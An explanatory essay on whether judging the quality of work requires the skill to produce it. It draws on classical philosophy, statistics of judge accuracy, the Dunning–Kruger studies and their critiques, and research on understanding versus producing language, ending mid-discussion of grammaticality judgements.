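# Does judging quality require the skill to produce it? Evidence from human expertise

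## What does it mean to say that judging work requires the skill to do it?

Producing a piece of work and judging one are different tasks, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Producing means doing the work oneself, such as writing a proof, finding a chess move or making a wine. Judging means saying how good a finished piece is, whether it is correct, or which of several pieces is best. Most people judge far more kinds of work than they produce. They choose builders, read novels and vote, usually without being able to build, write or govern. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how far to trust such judgements, and researchers in psychology and education have since measured them. The question also comes up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, where researchers disagree about whether people can oversee systems more capable than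 themselves.

It makes little sense to ask whether a diner who cannot cook can judge cooking in general, because her ability depends on what she is judging. She can tell that a piece of fish is raw in the middle, and a year in a professional kitchen would not make that judgment more accurate. If asked which of two restaurants makes the better stock, she may have a preference but not much confidence in it. She cannot tell whether the kitchen stored the fish safely, unless it later makes her ill.

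People who say that judging takes skill can mean different things. The strict claim is that nobody can judge what they cannot do. A milder claim is that skill at doing improves judging, so a cook will usually judge food better than a diner. Those who reject the strict claim often also believe that most people judge at a higher level than they produce. The judging gap is a person's ability to judge work minus their ability to produce it, so it can be negative.

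The strict claim rules out a positive judging gap, but the milder one does not. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of difficulty, a novice can write essays at level 2 and tell good from bad up to level 4, while an expert can write at level 7 and judge up to level 8. The expert is the better judge, but both can judge essays above the level at which they write. Evidence that experts judge better than novices therefore does not support the strict claim, and skill may still help with judging even if novices can judge above their own level.

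If researchers rank everyone in a group once for judging and once for producing, the average difference between people's two ranks is always zero, however well they judge. To find a gap in most people, researchers need a scale based on the work itself, such as the difficulty of a problem. They could then compare the hardest problem a student can solve with the hardest problem whose solution the student can check.

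### Users, makers and critics

Plato comes close to the strict claim in *Charmides*, where the speakers discuss whether there could be a general knowledge of who knows what. They conclude that someone with only this knowledge could not tell a real physician from a pretender, because a craftsman can recognise only others in his own craft. A similar idea is one explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that low scorers on a test overestimate their standing by more than others do.

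In *Republic*, Plato argues that the user of a tool, rather than its maker, knows whether it is good, because a tool's excellence lies in its use. A painter can paint a bit and reins, and a smith and a cobbler can make them, but only the horseman knows what makes them good. A flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes respond well, and the maker takes his word for it. The user therefore has knowledge, the maker has correct belief, learned from the user, and the painter has neither.

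This gives the unskilled less credit than it seems to, because the horseman can ride and the flute-player can play, though they lack the skill of making the tool. In a note to the passage, Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, cites Coleridge for the opposite view, that people who do things for others generally know more about them, as a groom knows more about horses than his master does. Both views are probably partly right, since the rider finds out whether the bit works today, but the smith may be the only one who can see that it will break next winter.

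In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and hold them to account. He considers the objection that the person who can judge whether a patient has had the right treatment is the person who could have given it, so physicians should answer to physicians, and the same goes for every other art. One of his replies is that every art has, besides its practitioners, educated people who have studied it, and we trust their judgement as readily as that of the professionals. Another is that a crowd can judge better than its individual members, since different people understand different parts of a poem or a piece of music. He also repeats Plato's point that users can judge better than makers, as a householder judges a house better than its builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than a carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

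Aristotle concedes that, taken one at a time, the citizens may well be worse judges than people with special knowledge. His view seems very different in Book VIII of the *Politics*, where he discusses the education of children. He writes that people who do not perform music can hardly be good judges of it, and that future judges must therefore learn to sing and play. He mentions an apparent counterexample, the Spartans, who did not learn music but said they could tell good melodies from bad ones. But he asks for very little skill from future judges. The children should start young and stop well short of the feats of professional contests, and they may give up playing when they are older.

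The best-known reply to the strict claim comes from Samuel Johnson, in a 1763 conversation recorded in Boswell's *Life of Johnson*. Boswell and two friends had written a pamphlet against David Mallet's tragedy *Elvira*. One of the friends, Dempster, had come to feel that they hardly had the right to abuse the play, since neither he nor Boswell could write one nearly as good. Johnson disagreed, saying, "You may abuse a tragedy, though you cannot write one." He added that a man may scold the carpenter who made him a bad table even if he cannot make one himself, because making tables is not his trade.

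Johnson's answer settles Dempster's worry about the right to complain, but it settles less about the ability to judge. The owner of a bad table has the advantage Plato described, since he eats at it every day and knows that it wobbles. Johnson assumes that a theatre audience is in the same position with a tragedy, but that is the point in dispute. A playgoer who knows she was bored may not know whether the fault lay with the play, the actors or her own mood.

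The philosopher Gilbert Ryle claims in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that judging a performance requires some of the skill needed to give it. Someone who does not know chess can see every move as clearly as a player can, but cannot tell a clever move from a stupid one. Ryle argues that performers and competent spectators apply the same rules and criteria, and look out for the same mistakes. He concludes that understanding a performance uses the know-how that goes into giving it, so a competent critic of prose or embroidery must at least know how to write or sew.

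Ryle adds that the critic needs less of this know-how than the performer, because the spectator only has to find what the performer has to invent. A good drama critic may be a poor playwright, and if following something required the full ability to do it, nobody could learn from a teacher. Ordinary chess players can follow part of a champion's strategy, and after long study perhaps all of it in a particular match, though they will never be as quick or as sure about the moves as the champion. Ryle thus rejects the strict claim but still holds that judging requires some minimum of the skill. He does not say how much, and reasoning about the concept of understanding could hardly settle it.

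Johnson and Ryle disagree largely because they have different kinds of judging in mind. Johnson's customer judges a result, whose quality becomes clear in use. Ryle's spectator judges how well someone is playing chess, move by move, before the game is over. Someone who knows no chess can still read the final score. Much work falls between these cases. A proof or a legal contract has results, but they may come late or stay hidden, and until they appear, anyone judging it can examine only the work itself.

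Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* lists five qualifications for a critic: good sense, delicacy (by which he means the power to detect small ingredients in a mixture), practice, comparison with other works, and freedom from prejudice. The list does not include the ability to make the thing being judged. Hume writes that practice gives people dexterity in judging just as it does in doing, but the practice he describes consists mostly of looking at many works of one kind and looking at the same work more than once. This makes it hard to test whether doing improves judging, because painters have also looked at more paintings than other people have, and their better judgment may come from the looking.

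Hume thought true judges were rare, but he granted that many people who have only a faint perception of beauty on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. How well a person judges may therefore depend on how much help they have.

### How to tell whether someone judges well

Testing a judge requires something to check the judgements against. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which that check is unusually clear. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. The others laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

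The key found in the cask provides a known answer, as a planted error in a proof does in some modern studies. Where no such answer exists, researchers rely on the agreed verdict of experts or wait for a later outcome. Hume makes the joint verdict of true critics the standard of taste, and he also takes it as a sign of Homer's greatness that readers in Paris and London still admire a poet who pleased Athens two thousand years before. If the experts' verdict is the standard, experts will match it better than anyone else, so their agreement with it can't show that they perceive more. Lasting fame comes too late for most purposes, and it may be partly due to luck or to what schools teach. Hume also noticed that judges can differ in skill even when there is no way to check their verdicts. If nobody had emptied the cask, he writes, the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine, but it would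 have been harder to prove this to the bystanders.

Reliability is how consistent judgements are, either between judges or when one judge sees the same work twice. Researchers can measure it even without a standard to check the judgements against. Validity is how closely judgements track the quality they are meant to measure. Researchers usually measure both with the correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. An r of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and an r of 0 means they have no such connection.

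Agreement between judges (reliability) is easy to confuse with accuracy (validity). If two markers' scores each correlate 0.5 with the true quality of a pile of essays, and their errors are independent, their scores will correlate only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other. They can look as if they are nearly guessing even though each knows something about quality. Two markers who both reward length will agree closely and may both be wrong. Judges can also differ because they notice different things, as Sancho's kinsmen did when they named different faults in the same wine and were both right. Other disagreements are matters of preference rather than error, as in Hume's example of the reader who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty.

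Low reliability does limit accuracy, because a judge whose marks for the same work change from day to day cannot be tracking anything very closely. Averaging several judges' marks raises that limit, which gives Aristotle's remark about the crowd a precise form. If four markers like the two above average their marks, the correlation with true quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.76. The gain depends on the markers making different mistakes, so averaging would not correct a preference for long essays that all four shared.

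When the judgement is a plain yes or no, the obvious score is the share of right answers, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 proofs contain an error. A lazy referee who passes everything is right 80 times. A careful referee flags 15 of the 20 faulty proofs but also 20 of the 80 sound ones, so she is right only 75 times, even though she is the only one of the two who can tell faulty proofs from sound ones. Researchers therefore count hits and false alarms separately. If the task is to find errors, a hit is a faulty piece that the judge flags, and a false alarm is a sound piece that the judge flags. The careful referee has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, while the lazy one has zero for both. A referee who flagged everything would have 100% for both and would be no better than the lazy one at telling the proofs apart.

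A judge's score also has to be corrected for luck. Ryle points out that a single bull's-eye does not show whether a soldier can shoot; one has to see more shots, at other ranges and in other winds. Similarly, someone who picks the better of two pieces by tossing a coin will be right about half the time, and will get at least eight out of ten right in about one of every eighteen sets of ten. Eight right out of ten is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge well, but eighty out of a hundred is very strong evidence.

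The form of the judgement also matters. To give a mark out of twenty, a judge has to keep a fixed scale in mind, and one teacher's 12 is another's 15. Choosing the better of two essays removes that difference, since a harsh marker is harsh to both. In comparative judgement, judges make this choice for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. This fits Hume's view that people learn only by comparison how much praise a work deserves. But a choice between two pieces cannot show whether either is good enough, since the better of two proofs may still be invalid.

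### What an imperfect judge gains by choosing

A judge does not have to be very accurate to be useful, provided there is something to choose from. Suppose that the quality of a set of pieces follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the judge's scores do too, with correlation r between them. Measure both in standard deviations from their average (a standard deviation is the usual unit of spread; about two thirds of the pieces lie within one of the average). The quality of any piece then splits into two parts:

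quality = r × judged score + a remainder unrelated to the score

Suppose the judge picks the piece with the highest score out of n. The remainder is unrelated to the score, so it still averages zero among pieces chosen this way. The expected quality of the chosen piece is therefore r times the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve. For four draws, that maximum is about 1.03, so a judge with r = 0.5 gains about 0.5 standard deviations on average. A piece at that level is better than roughly 70% of the pieces in the pool.

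| Pieces to choose from | Expected maximum | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 |

If the judge's own work is average for the pool, choosing the best of four pieces gets her, on average, something better than she would have made. This is true even if she judges fairly poorly. With r = 0.5, she would pick the better of two random pieces only two times in three. A stronger producer gains less by choosing. With the same r, someone whose own work is a full standard deviation above the pool's average would need to choose from nearly thirty pieces to get, on average, something better than her own work.

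The calculation depends on its assumptions, particularly the value of r, which can change for the same judge depending on how much the pieces differ in quality. Hume remarks that people readily say all tastes are equal when two works are close in quality, but find the idea absurd when somebody ranks the minor poet Ogilby with Milton. If a judge has r = 0.5 on a mixed pile, and her errors stay the same size, r falls to about 0.28 on a pile with half the spread in quality. Someone who can sort a school's essays by quality may therefore do little better than guess when ranking only the prize-winners.

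The remainder also has to stay unrelated to the score. Even when it does, the piece chosen from four tends to look 1.03 standard deviations above average when its quality is only about half that far above. If the producers learn what the judge likes and work on that instead of on quality, r falls and can reach zero or below. At that point, looking through more pieces doesn't help, because it only makes the judge more likely to pick the piece best designed to please her.

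## Can people who do a task badly recognise who does it well?

The best-known evidence comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), four studies of Cornell undergraduates that gave the Dunning–Kruger effect its name. They argued that in many fields, doing something well takes the same skills as telling whether anyone has done it well. On this dual-burden account, people who lack those skills make mistakes and can't see that they have made them. Most later research has looked at how people judge themselves, but the account applies equally to judging others, and part of Study 3 tested that directly.

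### Marking other people's tests

In Study 3, 84 students took a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back everyone in the lowest-scoring quarter (17 students) and the highest-scoring quarter (19 students). Each student received five tests completed by others, with the same average and spread of scores as the whole group's, and estimated how many answers were right on each. The correlation between a student's estimates and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers. The low scorers' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the high scorers' by about 1.8.

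The better students were better judges, but the weaker ones still did better than chance. If 17 people marked five tests each at random, their average correlation would usually fall within about 0.12 of zero, so the weaker students' 0.37 is very unlikely to be luck. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a judge with a correlation of 0.37 picks the better of two random tests about 62% of the time, and one with 0.66 does so about 73% of the time. These results fit the milder claim, that skill improves judging, much better than the strict one.

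The size of the difference is uncertain. With 36 students, it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to nearly twice the one observed. Kruger and Dunning also left out the middle half of the class, which makes the difference look larger than it would between two ordinary students.

I think the design of the test is a bigger problem.

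Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Students wrote no sentences themselves, and marking someone else's answer meant deciding the same question again. The study therefore compared one test of judgement with another, and it provides little evidence about whether a student who writes clumsy sentences can recognise good ones. Study 1 has the same limitation. Kruger and Dunning asked 65 students to rate how funny 30 jokes were, then scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Nobody wrote a joke, so the study could not show that bad comedians are bad judges of comedy.

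Kruger and Dunning wrote that judging quality requires the skill to produce it in some fields, such as grammar and logic, where doing well depends mostly on knowing the rules. But basketball coaches can understand the game without being able to dunk, and art appraisers can value fine calligraphy without the steady hand needed to produce it.

After marking the five tests, the students looked at their own again and re-estimated their percentile, meaning the percentage of other students they had beaten. The high scorers raised their estimate from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true 89th. The low scorers, who were at the 10th, went from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance. Kruger and Dunning concluded that low scorers cannot learn from better work because they do not recognise it. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a similar result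 among medical students who watched recordings of each other's interviews. The best students moved towards their supervisors' opinion of them, and the worst did not change their minds. In the grammar study, though, both groups raised their estimates of their test rank, and a rise makes a high scorer's estimate more accurate and a low scorer's less accurate.

Study 4 tested whether teaching people a skill would improve their judgement. The 140 students solved ten versions of a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only those cards could break it. The lowest-scoring quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten but thought they had solved 5.5.

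A random half of the students then worked through a short packet on how to solve such puzzles, while the rest spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own test answers right or wrong. Among the lowest quarter, the trained students correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers, while the untrained students correctly judged only 3.5, worse than chance. The trained students in this group also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

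Kruger and Dunning assigned the training at random, so their study is good evidence that knowing the method improves judgement. But the packet taught students to solve the puzzles, and anyone who can solve them can mark an old answer with no further skill. The study therefore leaves open whether people could learn to check such answers without learning to produce them. Also, unlike most skills, solving these ten puzzles depends on much the same insight each time, so a few pages could turn students who had solved almost none of them into near-perfect markers.

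### Why low scorers would overestimate themselves anyway

Across the four studies, participants in the lowest-scoring quarter averaged about the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at about the 62nd. Much of the later dispute is about whether this gap needs a psychological explanation.

Suppose everyone in a class guesses that they scored at the 65th percentile, however much they know. The lowest quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points. The highest quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23. A graph of these results would look like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though nobody in the class has more insight into their own performance than anyone else.

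Real guesses sometimes barely vary with scores. In Study 2, which used a 20-question logic test, the lowest quarter put their score at the 62nd percentile and the highest quarter put theirs at the 68th. According to Scientific American, both groups also thought they had answered about 14 questions correctly, but the lowest quarter averaged about 10 and the highest about 17. When guesses are only weakly related to scores, people with extreme scores tend to make less extreme guesses, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Because people also commonly rate themselves above average, low scorers will be much further off than high scorers.

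Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They replied that regression to the mean alone should make the top and bottom groups about equally wrong, whereas their lowest quarter was nearly four times as far off as their highest. This reply is weak because people also generally rate themselves highly. If everyone guessed the 71st percentile, the lowest quarter would be off by 59 points and the highest by 17, a ratio of about three and a half.

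If this explanation is right, high scorers should be the ones who misjudge their standing when a task feels hard and everyone guesses that they rank low. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in 2006, mostly with trivia quizzes, and their results largely fitted the prediction. Dunning objects that people often know when they don't know a piece of trivia, whereas a wrong answer to a logic problem can seem reasonable.

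Luck adds another distortion. Suppose two students would each average 12 out of 20 on a test, and both guess that they scored 12. One gets unlucky questions and scores 9, and the other gets lucky ones and scores 15. A researcher who sorts them by score would conclude that the low scorer is overconfident and the high scorer underconfident, although both know exactly how good they are.

One remedy is to measure skill separately from the test on which people estimate their performance. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites a study by Feld and colleagues that sorted economics students by their earlier grades and found a smaller effect, but still an effect. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of chess players, whose official ratings measure skill independently, as perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the effect. Dunning and his colleagues also report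 that correcting their own data for the unreliability of test scores made little difference.

Chris Dawson and David de Meza reached the opposite conclusion in *Psychological Review* in 2026. They reanalysed data from thousands of participants with a model that allows for randomness both in test scores and in people's predictions of them. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, the more able people then tended to be the most overconfident. The result evidently depends heavily on the statistical correction used, and researchers have not settled which one is right.

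This dispute matters less for judging other people's work than one might expect. A marker who adds five points to every essay overestimates them all but can still rank them perfectly. Overconfidence is an error in the average level of someone's estimates, and an overconfident person may be good or bad at telling better work from worse. Regression to the mean also doesn't explain why the high scorers in Study 3 marked other people's tests more accurately. Some of the low scorers had probably been unlucky on the first test and knew more grammar than their scores indicated, which would have made the two groups of markers more alike.

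### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Question-by-question judgements are closer to the ability a judge needs. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh and colleagues (2022) analysed people's confidence in their answers to a matrix reasoning task, in which they work out the missing part of a pattern. They distinguished two aspects of metacognition (a person's judgement of their own knowledge or performance). Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Efficiency is how good the judging process is after allowing for how well the person does the task.

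Poor performers had lower sensitivity, but efficiency was unrelated to performance. Poor performers were also appropriately less confident than good ones. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the dual-burden account is wrong and that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact.

In this study, the account is a poor explanation of why low scorers overestimate themselves. But their sensitivity was lower, and someone deciding whether to rely on a poor performer's verdict needs to know that. A student who half understands a puzzle has weak grounds both for her answer and for deciding whether it is right, so she can be a poor judge of it without any additional defect in self-knowledge. This is close to Kruger and Dunning's original idea that people use the same knowledge to produce an answer and to judge it, even if that does not produce the inflated self-ratings they wanted to explain.

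Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) found something similar when they compared mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores, using two studies of logic and grammar with more than 3,500 people each. In the model that fitted best, low scorers were worse at telling whether their answers were correct. Dunning cites this as support for the dual-burden account. The two teams disagree about what causes the Dunning–Kruger pattern, but both found that people who do a task badly have less information about which of their answers are right.

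How confident low scorers feel may depend on the task. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question English test and asked them to judge each answer. The low scorers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. People may well notice when they are stuck on a pattern puzzle, but a wrong choice of wording can sound natural to them.

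Dunning and his colleagues asked people how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people assume that the money grows by £5 every year and confidently answer £200. People with no theory about interest are more likely to realise that they don't know. Similarly, Kruger and Dunning remark that hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. A little knowledge of the wrong kind can therefore make someone a worse judge than no knowledge at all, which may be why the untrained students in Study 4 did worse than chance.

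In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their quiz score and say how sure they were of the estimate. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter got 47 out of 100 and guessed 71. In that quarter, students whose estimates were furthest off were the most sure of them, while the opposite was true among the highest scorers.

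Coutinho and colleagues take this as evidence that people's ability to judge their own knowledge depends on how much they know. But nearly all the errors in the lowest quarter were overestimates, so the students who guessed highest were usually the furthest off. Optimistic students may have given both high guesses and high confidence ratings. The relationship was also weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in confidence, and the lowest quarter were on average less sure of their estimates than the highest.

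Other data suggest that low scorers have a fairly good idea of how well they did. Ed Nuhfer and his team gave students 25 questions on scientific literacy and asked them to rate their performance on each one. Fortune (2023) reported that only 16.5% of the lowest-scoring quarter significantly overestimated themselves, and nearly 80% were fairly accurate. Dunning objects that the analysis used crude categories, such as whether people were more than 20 points overconfident. On a 25-question test, 20 points is five questions, so a student who got 8 right and thought she had got 12 would not count as badly overconfident.

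Some evidence from practical medicine does not depend on averages or percentiles. In one exercise that Dunning describes, 95 medical students performed CPR (emergency resuscitation), and an expert examiner failed 36 of them. Only three of the 36 realised at the time that they had failed. After watching a video of themselves, 17 realised it, which was a large improvement but still fewer than half.

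In another study, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a recording of themselves with an instructor. The students spotted about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors spotted more than six. The students caught 92% of the glove errors their instructors saw, but only 15% of the swab errors and 24% of the errors with cleaning solutions. An overall score would not show how much the students' judgement depended on which rules they had learned.

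Most of these studies ask people to judge their own work, which is probably harder than judging someone else's. The person who made a mistake has already failed to notice it once, and may not want to find it. In a SmartPlanet Q&A, Dunning said that other people tend to anticipate our competence better than we do, especially when we perform badly. But people who judge others' work can still be unaware of what they have missed. Caputo and Dunning put varying numbers of flaws into the methods of four studies and asked graduate students in psychology to criticise them. When the students rated their own performance, they did not account for how many flaws they had missed. They lowered their ratings after the researchers pointed out those flaws.

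### Why the best performers are hard to recognise

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, later extended the argument from people who do badly to almost everyone. He argues that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise the very best people and ideas. He calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator". If he is right, an average performer can spot someone worse than herself but will have trouble telling how much better the experts are.

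Dunning told SmartPlanet that he and his colleagues gave people a logical reasoning test, then showed them tests completed by other students and asked how many answers each student had got right. People were accurate about someone who had got 4 out of 20, but they thought someone with a perfect 20 had got only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for a correct estimate did not make them more accurate. According to Dunning, everyone agreed on who the poor performers were, but not on who the best ones were.

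His explanation is that people mark a correct answer as wrong when it differs from their own. Simple arithmetic shows how well this fits. Suppose a grader gets 13 of the 20 questions right, about the average on the logic test in Study 2, and marks an answer right only when it matches his own. He gives a perfect test 13, seven marks too low, because it matches his answers only on the questions he got right. If each question has five options, a test filled in by blind guessing will match about four of his answers, so he gives it about 4, close to its true score.

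He can also misrank the top performers. He will give 20 to someone who knows the same 13 answers and makes the same seven mistakes, but only 13 to the expert. This hardly matters if mistakes are scattered, because few people will share many of his. But if most people give the same wrong answers, as with compound interest, he will rate ordinary performers who share his errors above the expert.

The low scorers in Study 3 probably gave some credit to answers they would not have chosen. They had averaged about 9 out of 20 themselves. If they had only credited answers that matched their own, they would have given an average test about 7 when its true score was about 13, assuming that wrong answers were evenly scattered. The grades they gave were off by only about 3.5 points.

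Dunning also warns that asking more people can make things worse when too few of them can identify the best idea. Aristotle's crowd loses its advantage when most of its members share the same misunderstanding. Suppose that 40% of people know the compound interest answer and the other 60% all answer £200. One person chosen at random will be right 40% of the time, but a majority of eleven people will be right only about 25% of the time.

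A grader who sees only someone's answers has little reason to prefer them to his own, but an explanation might give him one. In Study 4, students who had solved almost none of the puzzles marked their own answers almost perfectly after a packet taught them a correct method. But someone who believes in the £200 answer can explain it too, and a listener who already thinks that money grows in a straight line may find that explanation more convincing.

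## Do people understand language that they cannot yet produce?

Research on language learning often tests the same people on both understanding and producing language, which Kruger and Dunning's grammar study did not do. Researchers call the ability to understand language receptive competence and the ability to speak or write it productive competence. Learners usually understand more than they can produce, but how much more depends heavily on the test. Understanding a sentence is also a different skill from judging it.

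### Four ways to test a word

Suppose a Hebrew speaker is learning the English word *draught*. In the easiest test, she sees the English word and picks the Hebrew translation from a list (recognising the meaning). In a harder one, she supplies the translation herself (recalling the meaning). The tests can also start from the Hebrew word, so that she either picks *draught* from a list (recognising the form) or writes it herself (recalling the form). Researchers usually count recalling the form as productive, though using the word unprompted in an essay is harder still.

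Laufer and Goldstein gave these tests to 435 students in 2004. Mochizuki's *Receptive and productive knowledge of frequent and infrequent vocabulary* reports that recognising the meaning was easiest, followed by recognising the form, recalling the meaning and recalling the form. Schmitt's *Size and Depth of Vocabulary Knowledge* compares the two recall tests. At the 2,000-word level, which covers fairly common words, the number of words whose English forms the students could recall was only 35% of the number they could translate into their own language. This fell to 30% at the 3,000-word level and 16% at the 5,000-word level. The youngest students took only the 2,000-word test, so weaker students probably don't explain why the gap was wider for rarer words.

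In *Receptive and Productive Vocabulary Sizes of L2 Learners*, Webb (2008) found a much smaller gap. He had 83 Japanese university students translate 90 words from English and another 90 into English, and a second version of the test swapped the two sets. When he required correct spelling, the students produced 88% as many words as they understood in the most common of three frequency bands, and 65% as many in the least common. When he accepted minor misspellings, the ratio was between 91% and 95% in all three. Evidently, many students had a rough idea of the English word but did not know exactly how to spell it.

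Webb suggests that the gap between understanding and producing words may be smaller for Japanese students than for others, because they often memorise words by translating in both directions. His results differ too much from Laufer and Goldstein's to support any single figure for the gap. According to Schmitt, Waring found that learners could even score lower on a difficult receptive test than on a fairly easy productive one.

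Many earlier studies compared a multiple-choice test of understanding with a production test that offered no choices. Webb objected that on the usual multiple-choice test, a learner who knows nothing about a word still has a 17% chance of getting it right. Someone who knows half the words and guesses the rest would score about 58%. To find out how much of the gap between the two scores comes from the choices, researchers need to test both understanding and production with and without them. Mochizuki did this by testing 85 Japanese students of English on 125 words.

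| What the student had to give | Choosing from five options | Recalling it |
|---|---|---|
| The Japanese meaning of an English word | 85% | 57% |
| The English word for a Japanese one | 78% | 40% |

Giving students options to choose from raised scores more than asking for the meaning instead of the English word. Options added 29 percentage points for meanings and 38 for English words, while asking for the meaning added only 7 points with options and 17 without. Blind guessing explains little of the gain from options, since a student who knew 82% of the meanings and guessed the rest would score about 85%. A more likely reason is that the correct answer is among the options, and a student with only a vague idea of a word can often rule out the others. Practice may also have helped, because the students met the same words in all four tests, which they took in order from hardest to easiest.

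*How Is Vocabulary Learnt* (González-Fernández, 2025) found a similar difference when it tested 314 Chinese and Spanish speakers on 20 English words. They recognised 81% of the meanings but recalled only 53% of the forms, even though the test offered an "I don't know" option and the instructions told them not to guess. When completing common word pairs, such as "peak season", they chose the right partner from four options 78% of the time but could supply it themselves only 59% of the time.

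According to Schmitt, a reader who knows a word's basic meaning can usually follow the text, because it already shows the word's grammar and the words that go with it. Producing the word takes more knowledge because a writer starts with only the meaning and has to supply everything else.

Learners may not use the words they can produce when prompted. Laufer (1998), in *The Development of Passive and Active Vocabulary in a Second Language*, compared school students in their sixth and seventh years of English. The older group understood many more words and could produce somewhat more when prompted, but the vocabulary in their essays was no richer. Students' scores for essay vocabulary were also unrelated to their scores for understanding words and producing them when prompted. Laufer compared two groups rather than following one for a year, but the result suggests that a learner's essays can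 be a poor guide to what she can understand.

### Infants' first words

Young children also understand words before they can say them. *Early lexical development* (Benedict, 1979) compared the first 50 words that eight infants understood with the first 50 they said. On average, the infants understood 50 words at about 13 months but did not say 50 until about 18 months.

*Individual Differences and Their Implications for Theories of Language Development* (Bates, Dale and Thal, 1995) describes a much larger study, in which the parents of 1,803 children filled in checklists of early language called the MacArthur inventories. Parents of children aged 8 to 16 months marked which of 396 words their child understood and which the child also said. At 16 months, the medians were 169 words understood and 40 said. Some children understood more than 200 words and said none.

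But this checklist could not have shown the opposite pattern, because parents could mark a word as understood, or as both understood and said, but not as said without being understood. Bates and colleagues left out that option because parents had found it hard to identify such words, and most assumed that a child who says a word understands it. Some parents may also have taken a child's attention or smile as a sign of understanding. In experiments that don't rely on parents' reports, understanding still comes well before speech. Bergelson reports in *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning* that infants begin to understand words at around six months, when hardly any of them speak.

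Part of this gap comes from difficulty controlling the tongue and lips rather than from not knowing the language. A child may understand a word for months before she can pronounce it. Bates and colleagues found that other early abilities, such as using gestures, were more closely related to how many words children understood than to how many they said. They concluded that comprehension is the better guide to what a child knows about language.

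Clark, in *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition*, describes the gap between comprehension and production as lifelong, since speakers understand more varieties of their language than they can produce. Someone from London, for example, may understand a Glasgow accent easily but imitate it very badly.

### When speaking comes first

Children sometimes say things correctly that they misunderstand when other people say them. According to Bates and colleagues, most researchers attribute such cases either to comprehension tests that were too demanding or to children memorising whole phrases without analysing them.

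The evidence from pronouns is harder to explain away. If a researcher shows a picture of an elephant hitting itself and says "The elephant is hitting him", many four- and five-year-olds accept the description. Yet children of that age mostly use "him" and "himself" correctly in their own speech.

Petra Hendriks and Jennifer Spenader argued in *When Production Precedes Comprehension* that the listener has the harder task here. A speaker describing the picture only has to find the best word for a meaning she already has in mind. A listener who hears "him" has to consider what else the speaker could have said, and work out that someone who meant the elephant itself would have said "himself". On this account, young children can't yet do this. However, the test may cause some of their errors. Conroy and colleagues later found far fewer errors when the story included another character whom "him"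 could plausibly refer to.

If Hendriks and Spenader are right, a person can produce something well and still be worse at interpreting it, because interpreting it requires considering alternatives. Judges of writing often have to consider alternatives too, since whether a word is well chosen depends on what the writer could have used instead.

### Judging whether a sentence is well made

Understanding a sentence means working out what it means, while making a grammaticality judgement means deciding whether it follows the rules of the language. A person can do either without the other. "Yesterday she go to the market" is ungrammatical but easy to understand, and a learner who gets the time from "yesterday" may not look at the verb. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense.

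Infants may learn the forms of speech before their meanings. Naigles (2002) argues that infants pick up speech patterns early and easily, and that learning what those patterns mean is harder. Adults learning a language often grasp meaning first, because they can use context and common sense to understand sentences whose grammar they have not mastered.

Vocabulary tests overstate how well learners can judge. Webb's students often knew what a word meant without being able to spell it, and such a reader could easily miss a misspelling. González-Fernández included a task closer to real judging. Learners saw five sentences containing the same word, two of which used meanings the test's designers had invented, and had to choose the sentences that used real meanings. Learners averaged 68% on this task, compared with 81% for picking a word's main meaning from a list, though some of the real meanings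 in the harder task were also less common.

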